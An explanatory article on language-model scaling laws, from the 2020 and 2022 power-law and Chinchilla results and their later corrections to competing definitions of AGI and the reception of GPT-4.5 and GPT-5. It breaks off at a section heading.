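# Scaling laws for large language models, and the advances that AGI may still need

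## What scaling means and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. Since about 2020, developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means training bigger networks on more text with more computing power. The gains have followed regular curves, and researchers have fitted formulas to them, called scaling laws, that predict how well a model will perform from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Nothing guarantees that larger models will follow the same curves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of scaling laws in late 2024, in remarks that Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, "They're not laws of the universe. They're empirical regularities." He said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

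Researchers disagree about how far this method can go. Some expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across cognitive work. Others expect it to fall short without ideas that current training lacks. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "scaling works" can mean several things and partly because researchers have not agreed on what would count as AGI.

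### How developers make a current model

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It uses a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the counts for their current models.

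Training begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage. Developers run a huge body of text through the network, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Developers measure this work, called compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP). According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese press report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

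The measure of success at this stage is the loss, the average error in predicting text that the model has not seen. Suppose the text runs "The kettle is on the" and the next token is "stove". A model might give "stove" a probability of 0.50, "table" 0.20 and "counter" 0.10, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Its loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one:

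−ln(0.50) ≈ 0.69

If the next word had been "table", the loss would have been −ln(0.20) ≈ 1.61. A model that had given "stove" a probability of 0.99 would have had a loss of only 0.01. If a full stop follows "stove" and the model gave it a probability of 0.80, the loss on the full stop is 0.22, and the average over the two tokens is about 0.46. A real evaluation averages over a very large number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. Some developers therefore call the loss log-perplexity.

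In OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the loss on OpenAI's internal code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. Despite the small difference, Pachocki associates the higher loss with fluent conversation and the lower one with the productive use of step-by-step reasoning. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* notes that such numbers can help to rank models evaluated on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. A tokenizer that splits "stove" in two changes the average loss even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

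Further training turns the base model into a product. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers and is adjusted towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward can come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made early assistants follow instructions. The reward can also come from an automatic test of correctness, such as the known answer to a maths problem or a program's unit tests. Training on such checkable rewards produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps use compute each time somebody uses the model. Developers can therefore increase a model's ability with more of this inference compute, as well as with more training.

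The loss does not reflect any of this later work. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically improves what a model can do without changing its perplexity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about RL. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws.

Pachocki and Kaplan describe the later stages differently, though. For Pachocki, pretraining creates the intelligence, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL "elicit" abilities already latent in the base model. Kaplan describes RL as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. If Pachocki is right, the base model limits what the later stages can achieve, so a stall in pretraining would eventually stall them too. If RL teaches new abilities, models can keep improving through RL even when pretraining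 loss stops falling.

### Four claims inside "scaling still works"

Somebody who asserts that scaling still works may mean any of the following:

- Loss still falls along the predicted curve as developers add parameters, data and compute.
- Lower loss still brings abilities that people can use.
- Developers can afford the next step.
- Continuing in this way would reach AGI.

Each can be true while the one after it is false, and evidence for one often passes for evidence for another.

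A falling loss does not by itself show that a scaling law is holding. A scaling law describes how loss changes as developers add model size, data and compute to a given training method, but loss can also fall because researchers find a better method. OpenAI's published curve drops steeply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without dividing the credit between them. The scaling law may have held exactly, or scaling may have begun to yield less than the law predicted while better methods made up the difference. Loss also has a minimum above zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how much of the remaining loss can be removed. Pachocki expects progress on this measure to slow near the minimum, and small gains there to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The second expectation is a conjecture, and a convenient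 one, since it would let a flattening curve count as good news.

The best evidence that lowering loss is useful is the record of abilities that appeared as loss fell. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results began once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He also admits that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and that loss does not correspond to any task people care about. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts the account of the mathematics but doubts that it shows lower loss was the cause, because when everything in a field improves at once, loss and ability will move together whatever the link between them. He also points out that the loss of OpenAI's base models changed little between GPT-4 and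 GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He thinks OpenAI's progress over most of that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, repeats an argument he first made in 2022 that measuring how well a program predicts words does not measure comprehension. The mathematical results are evidence against the strongest reading of this argument, that predicting words better would bring nothing of intellectual value. They don't show whether the ability behind them extends to work where nobody can check the answer.

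Developers may lack the chips or money to keep scaling even if loss keeps falling as predicted. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published after GPT-5 came out in 2025, discusses GPT-5 as an example. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips developers use to train models, at the start of that year. He thought the run would take at least 200,000 of them and probably more. A cruder calculation starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly trained on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. Multiplying by a hundred, then dividing by three because newer chips are about three times as good, gives about 800,000 chips for months, more than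 the estimated 500,000 OpenAI had. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments. By Epoch's estimate, it trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than the previous model.

Transformer interprets this as a pause, caused by the time it takes to build data centres and by the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The required growth rates support at least the first explanation. A hundredfold jump every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You calls unrealistic. A jump every three years requires it to grow about fivefold each year, which he thinks may be feasible.

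The sums have grown since then. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts Anthropic's agreements for computing capacity at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which cannot be canceled. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned in its share-offering prospectus that slow growth could leave it short of cash, because its costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use. Whether a company can afford the next increase in scale therefore depends partly on sales of its existing models.

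Different parts of the field's history provide evidence on each claim. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 and the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are evidence about the curve itself. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 to general disappointment, is evidence about usefulness and cost. The supply of text, like the supply of chips, limits the next step in scaling. RLHF and checkable rewards show how much ability developers can add without lowering the loss, and the ARC-AGI puzzles test whether that ability carries over to problems that are new to the model. Work on continual learning (retaining new learning after release) and on world models (internal models that predict how an environment will change) concerns what AGI may still need. The measured record of algorithmic progress helps in estimating both cost and the odds that somebody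 finds what is missing.

### What would count as AGI

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system that does at least as well as "a well-educated adult", both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. They adapted human tests to score machines on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

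The gain of 30 points came from seven of the ten abilities. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose from 0 to 7 points out of 10, and mathematics from 4 to 10. The scores for speed, retrieval of stored knowledge and long-term memory storage did not change. Long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning new information, was at 0 for both models. Under this scheme, a system with 0 for memory storage and full marks on everything else would score 90% and would not be AGI. Both scores predate the models of 2026, but a newer model would also fail the test if it lacked one ability.

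The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. This high bar helps to explain why the median expert who assumes that AGI will arrive this century puts it at 2050. A footnote to the same post instead uses "the top human performance" as the comparison, so even this definition leaves it slightly unclear what respondents were forecasting.

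OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, and the principles OpenAI published in 2026 put less weight on the term, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The charter's definition requires "most" work, while the Forecasting Research Institute's requires every occupation, and the charter sets no limit on cost. It also does not exclude physical work, so whether a system qualifies depends heavily on how one counts the value of building and nursing.

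People who agree about what scaling will produce can still disagree about whether it will reach AGI, because they may define AGI differently. Suppose more scale produces a system that works unattended and beats most professionals at law, accounting, programming and much else, but costs fifty times a human wage and forgets each job when it ends, unless it rereads its own notes. It would probably be AGI by OpenAI's definition, provided those professions account for most of the economy's value. It would be too expensive to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, though cheaper chips or more efficient methods might fix that without any new idea. It would also fail the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues because of its poor memory. Its notes would not help, because they designed their tests to measure the underlying ability, not a workaround.

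Under looser definitions, some current systems already count as AGI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a 2023 paper in which Google DeepMind laid out five levels, from "Emerging" AGI, which matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman". ChatGPT and Google's Gemini already count as "Emerging". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and finds that the systems scored in 2025 do not pass the stricter well-educated-adult test, which requires them to match such an adult across the full range of abilities, because their abilities are uneven. It also finds that Hendrycks and colleagues' test leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted should qualify.

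### Three positions

The most confident view is that current methods can reach AGI if developers scale them up enough. Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (quoted by Marcus). His list of what remained also included safety and more efficient use of compute.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has taken a middle position in interviews. He says developers should push scaling as far as it will go, but AGI may still need one or two more breakthroughs. If he is right, we would expect specific gaps, like the score of zero for memory storage, in systems that otherwise improve.

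Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any size, because a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves and text is a poor way to learn that. He does not object to neural networks in general, and he was among those who ridiculed Marcus for saying in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall.

Marcus holds that pure scaling has failed, and he expects reasoning models to do well mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate verified data in bulk. But he accepts that scale may be part of the solution alongside "genuinely new ideas". He is therefore closer to Hassabis than to LeCun on whether scale can help, though he thinks much more is missing than Hassabis does.

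## The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Most of what people call "the scaling laws" comes from two papers on pretraining, which OpenAI published in January 2020 and DeepMind in March 2022. Both report that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. They differ on how to split a compute budget between a bigger model and more text, and later work has mostly supported DeepMind's answer.

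### OpenAI's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many small language models and recorded the loss of each. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author. Nearly all the models were transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and they ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The text, about 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The team set aside 660 million of those tokens to measure loss. To isolate the effect of data, it also trained models on much smaller samples, down to 22 million tokens.

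Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as neither of the other two was limiting the model. Multiplying one of these quantities by a given factor therefore multiplied the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. The exponent determines how big the effect is.

| Quantity increased | Range over which the law held | Exponent | Loss after doubling | Loss after a tenfold increase |
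|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about a millionfold | 0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Training tokens | more than a hundredfold | 0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Compute, with the best model size for each budget | about a hundred-millionfold | 0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

The compute exponent matters most for arguments about cost. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. By their formula, 10 petaflop-days can bring the loss down to 2.37, 100 can bring it to 2.11 and 1,000 to 1.88. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11%, so the absolute drop shrinks from 0.26 to 0.23. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The paper acknowledged in 2020 that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale."

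The details of a network's design mattered much less than its size. The team varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and saw only slight changes in loss. Models with a lower loss on the Reddit-linked pages also had a lower loss on books and Wikipedia. A developer could therefore train some small models, fit a curve and forecast the loss of a larger one. But the team had no theory of why the laws held and warned that without one "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted."

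They also advised developers on how to spend compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. On a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the model has to halve the text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 5.4 times as big on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. OpenAI built GPT-3 along these lines, and other developers followed. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but their developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens.

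### DeepMind's formula and Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one series of runs, they fixed compute at each of nine levels and varied only the model size. At each level, loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models had too few parameters to represent all the patterns in the text, and larger models used up the compute before they had trained on enough text. The best size grew with compute as C^0.49, more slowly than OpenAI had found, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the best choice is to roughly triple both.

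They also fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the minimum loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^a is the additional loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the additional loss due to limited training. The team estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

The formula attributes most of Gopher's avoidable loss to too little training text. With 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, Gopher has a size term of 0.052 and a data term of 0.251, for a total loss of 1.99. To test whether a smaller model trained on more text would do better, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's size term rises to 0.083, but its data term falls to 0.163, for a total loss of 1.94.

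Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost everything DeepMind measured. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, it scored 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also took less compute to run, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

The comparison has weaknesses. DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and the new training set-up did better than Gopher's in a test on a smaller model. Some of the gain on the benchmarks may have come from this change. DeepMind also trained Chinchilla only once, and Hoffmann and colleagues list the lack of other large runs as a limitation. The valleys in the smaller experiments are stronger evidence for the advice on model size, and they also appeared on two other datasets.

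### Why OpenAI's advice on size was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the OpenAI study's mostly small models and its use of a single learning-rate schedule for all of them. The learning rate is the size of the adjustments made to a model during training, and developers usually lower it as a run goes on. OpenAI's schedule suited runs of about 130 billion tokens, so the losses recorded partway through were higher than shorter runs would have reached with schedules matched to their length.

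Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They began by copying the main features of OpenAI's method and found that the best model size grew as C^0.84 on one web dataset. (OpenAI's own figure was 0.88 before it corrected for the amount of text processed in each step, and 0.73 afterwards.) They then fixed one problem at a time:

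- OpenAI had left out the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns the result into a probability for every possible token. Including it lowered the exponent to 0.71.
- OpenAI had used the same warmup, an early period in which the learning rate rises gradually, for models of every size. Small models would have done best to finish training before it ended. A shorter warmup for them lowered the exponent to 0.60.
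- A separate learning-rate schedule for each run, the change DeepMind had thought important, only lowered it to 0.57.
- Tuning the size of the adjustments and the amount of text per step for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with no decline in the learning rate.

All the errors that mattered made small models look worse than they were or made their training seem to use less compute than it did. As a result, the amount of training text needed seemed to grow slowly with model size.

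Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI had left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table is a negligible share of a large model, but it can be half of a model with about 20 million parameters. When Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate training runs, with OpenAI's model sizes and its way of counting parameters, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

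Both explanations involve parts of the network that OpenAI left out and that matter mainly in small models. In both, the learning-rate schedule was a minor factor. DeepMind had largely been right about model size but wrong about why OpenAI got a different answer.

DeepMind had made a mistake of its own in fitting the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and refitted the constants. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. The new ones gave about 20. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published fit worse still.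 The refitted formula is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter survived, since DeepMind's other two methods had already supported it. The forecasts of loss changed more.

### What the formula predicts for larger runs

The original constants give this loss for Chinchilla's own run:

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.94

The larger runs below keep Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens.

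| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's run, 5.9 × 10^23 operations | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

With the 2022 constants, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072, the second by 0.051, and a third would lower it by 0.036. Each increase takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by about 70% as much, because it removes about 30% of the remaining loss above E. With the refitted constants, it removes about a third.

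The 2022 formula predicts that training with ten times as much compute as DeepMind used will lower the loss only from 1.94 to 1.86. A developer who gets this result has therefore confirmed the law, though people sometimes describe it as scaling "hitting a wall".

The formula cannot show whether such a small fall in loss is worth the money. By the 2022 constants, Gopher and Chinchilla differ in loss by only 0.06, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Unless the optimiser accounted for most of that gain, a drop in loss that looks trivial can noticeably improve a model's abilities.

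### The loss that no model can remove

E is often called the irreducible loss. Suppose a web page contains a stranger's phone number and each digit is one token. If the digits are random, the best any model can do is give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1, for a loss of −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.30 per digit. Ordinary prose is much more predictable, but its loss can't reach zero either, because the writer usually has some freedom in choosing the next word.

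Researchers infer E from how the curves flatten, so its value depends on the other constants in the fit. The 2024 refit raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, a change about as large as the whole gain that the 2022 constants predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. E also varies with the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) includes one set of fits in which E was about 1.86 for Wikipedia, 1.37 for Cosmopedia (machine-written textbooks and stories), and 2.40 for RedPajama (a broad mixture built mostly from web pages). The constants for one dataset therefore cannot be used to predict the losses that companies report on other text.

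OpenAI's 2020 formula had no such floor. Taken literally, it implies that the loss will approach zero with enough compute, which is impossible. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and estimated that their laws would break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Their estimate is close to the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla two years later.

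Leaving out the floor changes the forecast considerably at that scale. OpenAI's formula predicts that ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by 11%, while DeepMind's predicts less than 4%. A run that matched DeepMind's forecast exactly would therefore look like a serious shortfall to somebody using OpenAI's. Both formulas can describe small runs reasonably well, because the floor has little effect on the shape of the curve while the loss is far above it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor makes the exponents come out far too low. It also points out that a plot of loss against scale, with both axes logarithmic, should bend as the loss nears the floor. Such a bend is therefore not evidence that scaling is failing.

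### How well the formula forecasts

Recent tests have found more problems with the formula's loss forecasts than with the model sizes it implies. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the formula to smaller runs and uses it to predict the losses of larger ones. The errors grew as the gap in compute widened, and the paper calls the formula "not a great predictive model". This matters because scaling laws are meant to forecast the results of a run before it is trained.

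DeepMind's formula is inaccurate partly because it assumes that model size and data affect the loss separately. It adds a term for each, so extra text lowers the loss of a small model by exactly as much as it lowers the loss of a big one. OpenAI's 2020 formula allowed size and data to interact, and *Skaling* (2026) restores the interaction by adding one exponent to DeepMind's formula. This cut errors on runs outside the fitted range by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The revised formula could also match the accuracy of DeepMind's with as little as a tenth of the compute for the runs used to fit it.

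*On the origin of neural scaling laws* recommends dropping the formula and training a neural network to predict the loss from model size N and dataset size D. But its results support a power law when only one of the two changes. The squared error of a power law with a floor was about 1/10 that of the best exponential curve when model size varied, and about 1/24 when dataset size varied. An exponential curve would be much worse for developers, because the loss would approach its floor far sooner.

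Researchers also disagree about whether the formula has a theoretical basis. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* says it has none, but *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives DeepMind's formula as a special case of a slightly more general one. Such a derivation helps to explain the shape of the curve, but the constants still have to come from experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that the slope can differ between ranges of scale, so the law is a local description rather than a universal theorem.

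### What a real breach would look like

To show that a scaling law had broken, researchers would need a series of runs on the same kind of text, with the same training method and careful tuning at each size. The results would count against the law if the largest runs had a higher loss than it predicted, by more than the uncertainty in the fit, and the gap widened with scale. For example, the loss might level off well above E, or each tenfold increase in scale might remove 10% of the loss above E where it had previously removed 30%.

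The uncertainty is large enough that a modest departure from the scaling law could go unnoticed. For a hundredfold increase over Chinchilla's compute, the 2022 constants predict that the loss will fall by 0.12, and the 2024 refit predicts 0.09. A fall of 0.10 would be smaller than the first prediction but larger than the second, while a fall of 0.03 would be well below both.

Poor tuning can make the scaling law appear to change, as OpenAI's 2020 results showed. A model could also do better than the law predicts. If one had a loss of 1.6 on DeepMind's test text, split into the same tokens, the minimum would have to be lower than 1.69, though the loss could still be falling along a similar curve towards that lower minimum.

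The companies that train the largest models usually change their methods along with the size, so outsiders rarely get a series of models trained the same way at different sizes. A single disappointing release is therefore weak evidence about whether the scaling law holds.

### Why developers train small models past the optimum

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. Developers also pay to run the model each time somebody uses it, and that cost grows with the number of parameters, so many train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that a smaller model makes sense once a developer counts the cost of using it, and that by their formula a model 0.6 times the best size needs only about 20%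 more training compute to reach the same loss.

With the refitted constants, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would need 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, or about 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the smaller model would save 7 × 10^10 operations on every token it processed in use. These savings would exceed the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A developer with many customers would therefore use less compute overall with the smaller model, though one with few customers might not.

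The trade gets worse as the model shrinks. Matching Chinchilla's loss with 20 billion parameters would take about 16 trillion tokens and 3.3 times the training compute. The formula assumes that the model sees each token only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, so all of that text would have to be new. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would let a model trained with DeepMind's 2022 methods match Chinchilla, because the size term alone would exceed Chinchilla's entire loss above E.

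## GPT-4.5: a much larger model that disappointed

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with roughly ten times the compute it had used for GPT-4, and released it in February 2025. It improved on GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, by less than many people had hoped, and it cost far more to use. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model. The next flagship, GPT-5, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Some commentators took this as proof that scaling was over. Others think that GPT-4.5 did as well as scaling laws predicted, and that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

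### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, before GPT-4.5 was released, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* reproduces the main passages. Some OpenAI researchers doubted that Orion was reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks, and one employee thought it might be no better at coding.

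Bloomberg then reported, in an article NDTV carried, that Google and Anthropic had similar trouble. Three people told Bloomberg that a coming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations. One person familiar with Anthropic's work said the company had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, that beat the older Opus on evaluations, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost. In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His opinion carries weight because he had been an early advocate of bigger pretraining runs, though he had also just founded a company to pursue an alternative.

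Apart from Sutskever, the people describing the setbacks were anonymous, and none of them gave a loss figure. Readers therefore could not tell from the reports whether the new models had departed from a scaling law or had followed it and still disappointed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X with "There is no wall."

### Results, price and withdrawal

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) described it as the company's largest and best model for chat and compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

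| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests and scored four times as high in mathematics. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it got 62.5% right, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But a much smaller model that wrote out its reasoning did far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and bug-fixing. Testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the kind of query. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that "everything is a little bit better", in ways that were hard to point to, according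 to Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025).

The price difference was more obvious. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, listed GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10. Summarizing a 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens would have cost 90 cents with GPT-4.5 and 3.5 cents with GPT-4o.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it was unsure whether it would keep offering the model to developers in the long term. Only a month and a half later, it announced that it would stop, as tmychow recounts in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and had regarded this as "a big disaster".

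### How large the training run was

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's main training chip at the time, for 90 to 165 days. Epoch estimated the number of chips using satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 25,000 older chips, each with about a third of the performance, so GPT-4.5 would have used between 5 and 21 times as much compute. The midpoint is close to 10 times, or about 2 × 10^26 operations.

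OpenAI was also "aiming for another 10x jump", its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, says in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. No single cluster of chips was big enough, so OpenAI had to spread the training run over several.

A separate table by Epoch AI gives a much lower figure, 6.4 × 10^25 operations, or about three times GPT-4. Epoch fitted curves of benchmark score against compute for models whose compute it knew, then read off how much compute would normally produce GPT-4.5's scores. This method assumes that GPT-4.5 improved with compute as much as other models normally do, so it is a poor guide to the model's size. Compared with the estimate from chips, however, the figure suggests that GPT-4.5 scored like a model with about a third of its compute. When Epoch tested the method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by as much as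 5, so the shortfall could be an error of the method.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that OpenAI had found a better use for the money. Developers had usually spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training stages. Around September 2024, they learned to scale up the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Tripling the compute for the later stages then improved models at least as much as tripling the compute for pretraining.

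Epoch illustrates the difference by supposing, in round numbers, that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, OpenAI could have matched its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Tripling the post-training would have cost another $4 million, while tripling GPT-4.5's pretraining would have cost another $400 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

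According to Epoch, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it was short of time. Post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training problems, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and the public had been expecting something called GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

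Kourabi and Patel (2026), chip and AI industry analysts, go further and claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share one base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI made all the progress between those models without a new pretraining run of any size. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Whether returns had fallen

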